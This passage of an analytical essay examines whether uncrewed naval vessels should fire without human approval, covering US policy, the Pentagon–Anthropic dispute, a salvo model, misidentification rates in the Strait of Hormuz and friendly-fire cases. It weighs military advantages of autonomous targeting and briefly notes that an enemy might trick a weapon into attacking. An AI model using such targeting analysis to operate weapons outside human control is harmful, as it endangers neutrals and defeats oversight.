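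It is also hard to know how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, as described in Eisner's (2026) *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The watchdog examined projects that included target-recognition weapons, but its finding concerned the general AI guidelines, so it does not show that anyone skipped the weapons review.

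### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over who may set limits on the use of the company's Claude AI models. Anthropic did not allow customers to use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two restrictions. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

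The Pentagon's spokesman denied at the time that it was planning to remove people from decisions to fire, saying that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. Its stated objection was to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. Both sides could therefore agree that today's models should not fire weapons by themselves and still disagree about who should have the power to forbid it.

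The dispute also concerned a different kind of software from what guides an attack boat. Claude is a general-purpose language model, and the military was already using it to sort intelligence and suggest targets. NOTUS reports that it helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is a large role in choosing targets, but it is different from firing the weapon.

### A new directive, due in September

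The Pentagon's side of the argument became government policy on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum does not mention Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or block its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits.

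The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December no revised version seemed to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version without releasing it. The memorandum also required a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret anyway.

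The memorandum leaves it unclear what the revision will contain. Much of it is about speed, and it directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as allowing people to watch what a system does and correct it if necessary. Applied strictly, that definition would be a problem for any armed vessel that loses contact with its owner. The revision could therefore speed up the reviews without making unrestricted engagement more acceptable.

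Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, worried about the reviews themselves. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to weapons attacking American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

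This objection is as much military as moral, and it applies well to ships. A navy that operates far from home needs foreign ports, and it could quickly lose one by sinking a host country's ferry. Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had studied this kind of manipulation. When NOTUS spoke to the senator about a week after the letter, Hegseth's office had not replied.

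### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress may set some of the rules itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would put the directive's phrase about human judgment, and its review process, into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what the bill would require of an autonomous weapon:

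- human operators can supervise it, and can intervene or stop it
- a fail-safe mechanism lets them take manual control
- it gives its controllers adequate monitoring data
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

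These provisions would be significantly tighter than the directive because they would require intervention and manual control. Horowitz's example of an acceptable weapon, a missile that nobody could call back after launch, would seem to fail that requirement, as would an underwater vehicle out of radio range. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the wording.

But even this bill would not require a person to approve each attack. A vessel that fires unless its supervisor stops it could meet every item on the list. According to NOTUS, the text does not explain what would count as appropriate human judgment. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

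On 30 September Hegseth announced the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that draws on all the services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service would also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

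The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set target dates of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting limited operations. A new combatant command needs a law from Congress, although according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one.

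The name is somewhat misleading, because the command's published mission does not call for vessels to fire without human approval. The memo describes the mission as building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. People could pilot most of those systems remotely. Still, the command will probably give the United States many more vessels that could fire without human approval.

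### What China and Russia say

China's public position sounds stricter than the American one. In 2018 it said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
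- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them after they start.
- They kill indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- They learn by themselves and can develop beyond what people expect.

Analysts generally take this to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, and very few would. Even a vessel under unrestricted engagement might fall outside the ban. It would be lethal and arguably indiscriminate, but it would lack two of the five characteristics if its owner fitted a radio command to stop it and left out software that learned during the mission. China could support this ban without giving up any weapon it is known to be building.

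The paper sets stricter conditions for "acceptable" weapons, which must stay under human control and let people suspend them at any time. A submerged vehicle that cannot receive messages might not qualify. Under the paper's definitions, many weapons are therefore neither clearly banned nor clearly allowed, possibly including China's large underwater vehicles.

Russia opposes any new treaty and says the existing laws of war are enough. It says people should keep control of weapons but each country should decide what form that control takes, a position that commits Russia to very little.

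The most specific evidence about Russian practice concerns an aircraft, a small attack drone called the V2U. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had recovered a powerful Nvidia processor and a camera system that appeared to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images.

These parts make the claim plausible, but do not establish what Russia permits the drone to do. The V2U also carried a mobile-phone modem, which might have let an operator watch or intervene. Ukraine has reasons to present its enemy's weapons as reckless. Even if the agency is right, a drone that looks for particular kinds of target follows a different rule from a vessel that attacks everything unfamiliar. The V2U is evidence that Russia may have dropped human approval for some attacks on land, but not of unrestricted engagement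 at sea.

### What rivals assume about each other

Governments tend to be suspicious where such information is missing. The White House asserts in its June memorandum that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the public text gives no examples. Secret intelligence may support the claim, but the published evidence about China mostly concerns its vehicles' payloads and range. Horowitz's point about China's tolerance for imperfect systems is also narrower than the White House's claim, because a navy might field an unreliable vehicle early and still insist that a person approve its attacks.

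A Chinese planner could make an equally alarming case against the United States, though the evidence would not show that it intends to let its vessels attack whatever they fail to recognise. Some of the new American rules may be classified, and Hegseth is creating a command for autonomous warfare. American officials say a human is always in the loop, but their own directive does not require one, so the planner might conclude that they are lying.

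Such beliefs can still affect policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the rules must consider what adversaries are doing, because American forces will have to respond to their new capabilities. But satellite photographs can show the size of a new vessel's hull without showing whether its software requires human approval before firing.

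## What does a fleet gain in combat by dropping human approval?

Supporters say that dropping human approval would let a fleet fire sooner, keep fighting when its radio links fail, and field more vessels than it has people to operate. All three claims have some merit, but most of the evidence comes from drones whose operators still choose the targets.

### The case at full strength

In *Letting Go of the Loop*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Heins (2018), a US Air Force major, expects an enemy to automate the decision to kill so that it can act faster than American forces can respond. A control link is also a weakness, because an enemy can trace, jam or hack it. Autonomous weapons can be cheap, and Heins thinks a swarm of 1,000 small drones, costing about $1.5 million, could make it unsafe or impossible to fly aircraft from a carrier. Heins compares autonomous weapons to the machine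 gun. In 1893 a British colonial force with five machine guns killed about 2,000 Matabele fighters in what is now Zimbabwe and lost five men, yet European armies were slow to change how they fought.

The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* examines Replicator, the programme the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The paper predicts that China would begin an invasion of Taiwan by attacking communications, including American satellite links and GPS. It concludes that the United States needs weapons that can finish a mission with no human contact. Such weapons would also need fewer people, so commanders could more easily use them close to the Chinese coast.

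Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS call the radio link a "tether" and consider it the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share.

In the worst case for a side that requires human approval, the enemy jams all communications in the first hour of a war. That side's uncrewed vessels hold their fire because they can't receive approval, while the enemy's keep fighting. It therefore loses the use of part of its fleet before any of its ships are hit.

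Nobody has yet seen a fleet gain an advantage in combat by dropping human approval. Heins admitted in 2018 that there was little to go on beyond speculation, and advised the United States to start with defensive weapons. The Belfer Center study, whose timeline of Replicator ends in December 2024, estimated that fully autonomous weapons were at least five years from being ready. Software has improved a great deal since then, but Bondar and Mande wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet fielded a weapon that handles the whole job alone.

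### How much time does an attack allow?

Speed matters most in defence against missiles. In early 2024 a Houthi cruise missile reportedly came within about 1.6 kilometres of the American destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun engaged it. The National (2024) calculated that the missile, travelling at roughly 300 metres a second, could have been five seconds from hitting. Nobody could reliably consider and approve a shot in that time. But the restrained side also leaves its close-in guns on automatic, so it is at no disadvantage in this kind of defence.

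People can also work faster than the argument for autonomy usually assumes. The destroyer *Carney* engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during a deployment that ended in May 2024. Its captain said the crew had between nine and 20 seconds in total to deal with a ballistic missile (Nieberg 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time they had to judge whether it was coming towards them and whether they could reach it, and make sure that nobody was on deck. They were trained, expecting attacks and sitting next to their own sensors. An operator hundreds of miles away with a poor video feed would be slower.

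Attacks on ships usually allow much more time. A Corsair attack boat at 35 knots takes about 23 minutes to cover 25 kilometres, and a large Chinese underwater vehicle at its claimed top speed would take 40 minutes. A minute or two spent on approval matters little at those speeds. The delay matters more if a small boat, low in the water, goes unnoticed until it is two kilometres away, because it then arrives in less than two minutes.

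Approval could also become slow if many vessels needed it at once. If 20 vessels find targets at the same moment and one officer spends 30 seconds on each, the last vessel waits ten minutes. The officer may start agreeing to everything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that people who supervise fast machines tend to become rubber stamps. The group is worried about losing human control, but its warning also supports the case for dropping approval, since an approval given without time to think causes delay and prevents few mistakes.

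### What happens when the link fails

The US Navy lost contact with two dozen drone boats in August 2025, without any enemy involvement, when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. The boats drifted off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published as *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled to carry enough data to control several vehicles at once. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the service was still worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere.

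Russia's experience is the closest thing to a wartime test. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Russia had planned to use attack boats widely in 2026. Around the start of February, SpaceX blocked the unauthorised Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using, and UNITED24 Media reports that this disrupted the plan. In June, Russian boats attacked the coast near Odesa, and Ukraine destroyed them all. According to The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026), the boats carried smuggled terminals.

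These accounts depend heavily on one official from a country at war with Russia. If they are right, losing a link can stop a naval campaign before it starts. Russia looked for more terminals instead of sending boats to choose their own targets, possibly because it had no software it trusted to do this.

Jamming has drawbacks too. Russia has a system that can jam Starlink, but each unit fills six trailers and emits a signal strong enough to make it easy to find, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026). A fleet trying to jam a whole patrol area would reveal its own position.

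The best data on how much autonomy helps against jamming come from small Ukrainian aerial drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study by Bondar, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units needed one or two drones to hit a target, down from eight or nine. People still decided what to attack, although these numbers are often used to argue for autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the software took over for only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, where jamming and unsteady piloting had been causing crashes. The largest measured gain from autonomy in this war therefore came from better steering, which a navy can adopt without giving up human approval.

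Remote piloting needs a continuous link, usually with video. A vessel that steers itself needs contact only to request approval to fire, and the reply can be a single word, although the person giving it will probably want to see a picture first. A short message will sometimes get through jamming that would ruin a video feed. Commanders could also give some approvals in advance.

Some vessels, however, cannot get even a short message through when they meet the enemy. The problem is worst for underwater vehicles, which would have to come up to ask for approval. Dropping the requirement may let them attack when they otherwise could not, and this seems to me the strongest part of the case for dropping it.

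### How many people would it save?

Bondar and Mande count three to six people for each drone strike, including a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Only the commander approves the strike, so software that did the piloting would save most of the labour and still leave that decision to the commander.

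As a rough estimate, suppose 100 boats are at sea, each meets two contacts a day that require a decision, and each decision takes five minutes. The decisions would take about 17 hours of work a day, which three people could share. Steering the same boats by remote control around the clock would take 2,400 hours a day, or 300 eight-hour shifts.

The average understates the burden on the side that keeps human approval, because contacts would come in bursts. A navy would need enough officers for the busiest ten minutes of a battle, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. The extra officers would be a real expense, but they would cost much less than a pilot for every boat.

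### A simple model of a missile battle

How much would a short delay, or a few silent vessels, change the result of a battle? Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, developed a set of equations that can help. Wills (2022) describes them as a standard way to understand combat with cruise missiles. In the version that Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, sets out, two fleets fire all at once, and each side's losses are:

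**ships lost = (accurate missiles fired at the fleet − missiles the fleet stops) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship**

A "lost" ship is out of action but not necessarily sunk. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action. In the model, defences stop every missile until they run out of capacity, and every later missile hits.

Suppose two fleets of ten ships fight each other. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, can stop three incoming ones, and is out of action after two hits. Each fleet therefore faces 40 missiles and stops 30. The other ten hit, putting five of its ships out of action.

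Now suppose only three quarters of the restrained fleet's shots get approval in time. It fires 30 missiles, and the unrestricted fleet stops them all and loses no ships. The restrained fleet still loses five. If both sides have enough missiles for a second round, the ten unrestricted ships can destroy the five remaining restrained ships.

But the unrestricted fleet is firing at things it has not identified. If a quarter of its missiles go to fishing boats, decoys or empty tankers, only 30 reach the restrained fleet, which stops them all. Neither side then loses a ship, so the unrestricted fleet no longer has an advantage.

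A change of one quarter in the number of missiles has such a large effect because the defences were already stopping most of them. Even a 10% cut, from 40 missiles to 36, reduces the hits from ten to six. The effect depends heavily on how good the defences are, as this table of the unrestricted side's losses shows:

| Missiles each unrestricted ship can stop | Ships lost if the restrained fleet fires 40 | Ships lost if it fires 30 |
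|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Late approval changes the result only when defences are neither weak nor very strong. Against weak defences, 30 missiles are enough to disable the whole fleet, and against very strong ones, 40 missiles achieve no more than 30.

Other small changes can matter as much. Cowden, in *Distributed Maritime Operations*, works through a battle between two fleets of six ships, in which each side loses about four and a half. If every ship in one fleet can decoy one more missile, that fleet's losses fall by half. Extra ships are even more valuable. If the restrained fleet in the first example had 12 ships instead of ten, it would lose two ships and disable three, even with a quarter of its shots still coming too late. Hughes found that having more ships was the most consistently useful advantage a fleet could have, so a navy that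 could afford either two more ships or a faster approval system might do better to buy the ships.

Cowden stresses the value of hitting the enemy before it can launch. In the ten-ship example, a fleet that loses five ships before it fires has only 20 missiles left to send against an enemy that can intercept 30, so none get through. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about five and a half minutes to travel 100 kilometres. If the two fleets find each other at the same moment, the side that requires human approval has most of that time to approve its own shots. At 25 kilometres, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. More often one fleet finds the other first, and Cowden attributes firing first to better scouting.

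These figures are not a forecast, because the three-quarters share is invented and no published data show how many approvals would come too late in a real battle. Hughes describes a study that matched the model to 14 battles from the two world wars, but the study had to use what happened in them, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Real defences also let some missiles through before being overwhelmed and stop others afterwards. Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, added chance to the equations, which would turn the sudden drop in the example into a steep slope.

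A steep slope may still be realistic. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) uses a different method to study large swarms, including a case with 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders. As the number of defenders rises, the defence goes quite suddenly from failing to succeeding. The number needed varies with the model, so a commander would have trouble knowing whether a fleet had enough defenders.

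### Which gains come from which choice?

The entire benefit when communication links fail comes from dropping human approval, as does the saving in officers. A vessel gets both benefits even if it attacks only ships it has identified as enemies.

Dropping identification probably saves more time than dropping human approval. By early 2025, recognition software on Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target from about one kilometre in combat, or two in good conditions, according to Bondar's earlier study. Ships are larger than tanks, so software should recognise them from farther away, but radar can detect a ship at 25 kilometres or more. A 35-knot boat that detected a contact at 25 kilometres and had to close to two to identify it would need 21 minutes, during which the contact could shoot at it. Waiting for approval might add a minute or two. A vessel that did not need to identify contacts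 could fire a missile as soon as one came within range.

If the two fleets were alone at sea, that would be a large advantage. Anywhere else, some of the missiles would go to the wrong ships, with the number depending on the traffic and how well the software recognises friendly ships. The enemy could increase the waste by deploying cheap decoys. An autonomous vessel that still identified its targets would avoid much of this waste and keep working when jammed, so a navy worried mainly about its radio links does not need unrestricted engagement.

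### What neither choice can fix

A vessel has to find a target before any rule about firing matters. The commander of Ukraine's naval drone unit told the Associated Press that its results had "reached a plateau" (*As sea drones force Russia to retreat*, The Hill). Russian warships now barely leave port, so the drones' operators had few targets even though they were free to attack.

Missiles run out quickly. The Belfer Center study cites wargames in which the United States used up its long-range munitions within the first week of a war over Taiwan. One of the main American anti-ship missiles costs $3 million and takes two years to build. Cowden notes that crews often cannot reload such missiles at sea. A vessel that carries four must therefore go home after firing them, whether or not a human approved the shots, and it will go home sooner if it fires at everything.

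Vessels also need power and repairs. The software that lets a vessel work alone uses a lot of energy, which will probably force compromises between speed and performance, according to the Belfer Center study. When something breaks, nobody is aboard to fix it. In a US Navy test off California, reported by Jeans for Reuters, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water.

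Two naval officers from the coalition supporting Ukraine told a conference that the success rate of Ukraine's attack boats had fallen sharply as Russia improved its defences, The Maritime Executive reported. Some of those defences work by jamming, which a more autonomous boat might survive, but removing human approval does not make a boat any harder to hit with a machine gun.

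## How often would such a ship attack the wrong target?

In a busy strait, a warship that attacked every ship it did not recognise would nearly always attack the wrong one, even if it almost never mistook a friendly ship for an enemy. Neutral ships usually far outnumber enemy ships, and under this rule all of them would be targets. The size of the problem depends on how well navies can tell ships apart and how many neutral ships stay in the area.

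### How navies tell whose ship it is

Warships and military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. One craft sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the other automatically sends a coded reply. A correct reply identifies a friend, but a missing reply does not prove that a craft is an enemy, because a fishing boat or a friendly craft with a broken transponder won't reply either.

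Some friendly ships also stay silent on purpose. An enemy can trace a radio reply, so a warship trying to hide may turn off its transmitters. A deeply submerged submarine cannot reply by radio at all. Under unrestricted engagement, such ships must either reveal themselves to the enemy or risk attack by their own side. Their navy could bar the uncrewed vessels from attacking in certain areas, but it would need a working radio link to change those areas as its ships moved.

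Most large merchant ships carry the Automatic Identification System, or AIS, which broadcasts a ship's name, identity number, position, course and speed. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, and nothing in a message proves that its contents are true. A crew can switch AIS off or enter a false name, and someone else can broadcast messages that appear to come from a ship that does not exist.

Sharma (2026) notes in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that a tanker that turns off its AIS loses its easiest form of public identification but remains visible to radar and satellites. Ordinary radar gives a ship's position, movement and rough size, which may not be enough to tell a tanker from a naval supply ship. Imaging radar can do better. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes software that uses radar images to classify ships without AIS and estimate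 their tonnage. The software handles only some classes of vessel because its developers lacked data on most of the others.

Cameras can show a ship's shape and sometimes its name, but darkness, haze and spray shorten their range, and an enemy can disguise a boat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates a way to detect disguised uncrewed boats by checking whether a boat moves like the kind of vessel it resembles. Its models of harmless behaviour are based on public collections of ship images and an archive of vessel traffic.

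Underwater vehicles depend mostly on sound. Engines and propellers make distinctive noises, but these change with a ship's speed and load, and with the water the sound travels through.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The conflict between the United States and Iran shows how bad these signals can get. In 2025, about 138 vessels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats (JMIC, 2026). In the four days to 11 November 2026, about 34 a day went through with American help. Independent tracking found from a few to about a dozen others each day.

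Many ships cross the Strait of Hormuz without AIS. The tracking company Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) recorded 12 transits on 16 September, 11 of them with AIS off. All six ships it listed for the following day had AIS on, although Windward can miss ships with AIS off when no satellite is covering the area. Crews have good reason to turn AIS off, since JMIC reports that Iran particularly attacks and harasses ships that have it on. A warship that treated the lack of an AIS signal as a sign of hostility would attack neutral ships whose crews had turned it off for safety.

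Even when ships broadcast their positions over AIS, the broadcasts are often wrong, because AIS relies on satellite navigation, which both sides have been jamming and faking. An expert told Lloyd's List that neighbouring countries' drone defences add to the interference. Windward found that interference affected nearly 1,100 ships within a day of the first American attacks on 28 February, and more than 1,650 on 7 March. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships that falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in May, tracking data showed about 120 ships in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, travelling at nearly 50 knots.

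Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that the interference had eased by August but was reaching up to 1,000 ships a day in mid-November. Shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Software can easily reject a position that puts a tanker in the desert, but a plausible false position is harder to catch. In November a large Iranian tanker called the *Khat Shekan* appeared on tracking sites and seemed to sail past the American blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no registration number and no earlier voyages, and that analysts think it may not exist. Some real ships also use false identities. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that collects merchant ships' reports, says that 18 ships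 left through the strait with AIS on in one week, and marks four of them as flying false flags.

Small craft are even harder to identify, because most do not have to carry AIS. On 26 September, Windward's satellite images showed about 75 fast boats off Khasab, on the Omani side of the strait, according to MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026). False AIS positions also occur outside the Gulf. The same report describes a Chinese research ship that was between Taiwan and the Philippines while its AIS gave a completely different location.

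### Five hundred ships, ten of them enemies

Suppose 500 vessels are in a strait. The unrestricted side owns 20, its enemy owns 10, and the other 470 are neutral. The real total could be larger, since Windward counted 983 vessels in the Gulf in mid-September.

The unrestricted side's uncrewed vessels recognise their own ships 99% of the time and attack anything they don't recognise as their own. After meeting every ship once, they will have attacked all ten enemies, all 470 neutrals and, on average, 0.2 of their own ships. That makes about 480 attacks, of which 2% are on enemies. Better recognition of friends would hardly change this, because nearly all the mistaken attacks are on neutral ships.

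Suppose the same vessels attack only what they recognise as an enemy, still with no human approval. Their software detects 95% of enemies and wrongly flags 1% of other ships. On average they attack 9.5 enemies and 4.9 other ships, so about 66% of their attacks are on enemies, and the improvement comes entirely from identifying targets.

The result is still worse than "95% detection and 1% false alarms" might suggest. When enemies are a small share of all ships (a low "base rate" in statistics), even rare false alarms can account for a large share of the attacks. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, only 28% of the attacks would be on enemy ships.

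The unrestricted rule does much better if the neutral ships leave:

| Neutral ships remaining | Attack everything unrecognised: share of attacks on enemies | Attack only recognised enemies: share of attacks on enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 470 | 2% | 66% |
| 157 (a two-thirds fall) | 6% | 84% |
| 47 (a 90% fall) | 17% | 93% |
| 5 | 66% | 97% |

Unrestricted engagement is therefore accurate only if nearly all other traffic has left the area. Traffic through Hormuz had fallen by about two thirds by November, after nine months of missiles, drones and mine warnings. UKMTO measured a fall of about 90% in early August, but it could count only ships with AIS on. Even with a 90% fall, five out of six attacks under the unrestricted rule would be on the wrong target.

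Wrong attacks also use up ammunition. If a vessel with four missiles met ships at random among the original 500 and fired one at each, it would run out without attacking an enemy about 92% of the time. In the earlier model of a missile battle, the unrestricted fleet lost its advantage when it wasted a quarter of its missiles.

Even if the unrestricted side's uncrewed vessels recognize its own ships 99% of the time, the risk to those ships adds up, because each meeting is another chance for a mistake. If each of the 20 ships meets an uncrewed vessel once a day for 30 days, and the errors are independent, the vessels will attack about five of the ships. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same ships, since a ship with a broken transponder is likely to fail the check every time.

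### How good is recognition software?

The percentages in the example are invented, and published tests of recognizing ships by sound have produced much lower ones. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, collected 4,521 hours of underwater recordings off western Canada. After training on these and on general audio, their software sorted ships into four types (cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs) with 62% accuracy. In a separate test, it identified the individual ship a little over half the time, from among ships it had been trained on.

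Unrestricted engagement depends on telling familiar ships from unfamiliar ones, and *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) tests a similar task. The software had to accept the types of ship it was trained on and reject all others. It wrongly rejected 30% of sound clips from ships in its training data and 45% of clips from new ships of the same types. Much of what it treated as an unknown type was a ship missing from its training data. Its score for separating known from unknown types, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, fell from 71 to 54 when the known types came from new ships.

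A navy can record all of its own ships, so it should do better than this. It probably also has secret recordings of enemy warships, and it can combine sound with radar and cameras. But a friendly ship with a damaged propeller, or an allied ship that has just arrived, could still sound unfamiliar. The navy could set the software to treat doubtful matches as friendly, but that would spare more enemies.

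### When people approved the shot

People make these mistakes too. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain approved the launch of two missiles. All 290 people on board the airliner died. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them.

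During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft within a fortnight, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The software classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, the aircraft's identification transponder (IFF) did not respond, and the crew accepted the classification. In the case of the F/A-18, by some accounts, the crew had only ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the battery, which was in automatic mode, fired by itself. If those accounts are right, the second incident is stronger evidence against automatic fire than against human approval.

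The US Navy has published an unusually full account of a more recent case. On 22 December 2024, after a Houthi attack on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their jet. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off, and the watch team did not know it was down. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft kept dropping out. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.

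The *Gettysburg* had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the mistake on too little joint training, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged it firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of a possible friendly-fire incident then spread without anyone giving orders. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command the next month.

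These cases suggest that human approval does very little to prevent error when the officer relies on the same faulty display as everyone else. In the example of 500 ships, if an officer checked every proposed attack against separate evidence and caught half of the false alarms, the share of attacks aimed at enemies would rise from 66% to about 80%. An officer who only read the software's label might not improve that share.

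But the same cases don't support unrestricted engagement. A weapon under that rule would have fired at the Iranian airliner however well its sensors worked, because the aircraft was not American. It would also have fired at the Tornado, and at both of the *Gettysburg*'s targets unless it recognised them by some means other than IFF. The *Vincennes* case is a reasonable argument for trusting good software over a frightened crew, but only if the software is used to identify the target.

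### Do machine errors repeat?

Defenders of human approval reasonably reply that software can make the same mistake on every vessel in a fleet. Suppose 100 vessels each meet a different ferry of the same design, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a target. If the errors are independent, the vessels will attack one ferry on average. If the vessels share a fault, there is a 99% chance that they attack none and a 1% chance that they attack all 100. The average is the same, but the shared fault could cause a catastrophe, and tests that never included that kind of ferry would not reveal it.

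The *Gettysburg* investigation supports part of this argument. A senior officer said the IFF software problem was "across the board", not just on cruisers. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, but they rarely shot at friendly jets. Crews on other ships may have noticed the fault and worked around it, although luck and the *Gettysburg*'s other problems probably explain some of the difference.

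Human mistakes also repeat when crews share the same training and equipment, as the Patriot crews did. Once engineers understand a software fault, they can correct it everywhere. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis since the shootdown. But a software fix helps much less if the vessels are out of radio contact, because they will keep making the mistake until they come home. The danger of repeated errors is therefore greatest for the underwater vehicles that have the strongest military case for dropping human approval.

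### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests off California involved control failures, not mistaken identity. On 23 June 2025 an uncrewed boat under tow capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the first report of the accident, quotes a Navy spokesperson blaming an "inadvertent command" that started the uncrewed boat's engine. The Navy would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

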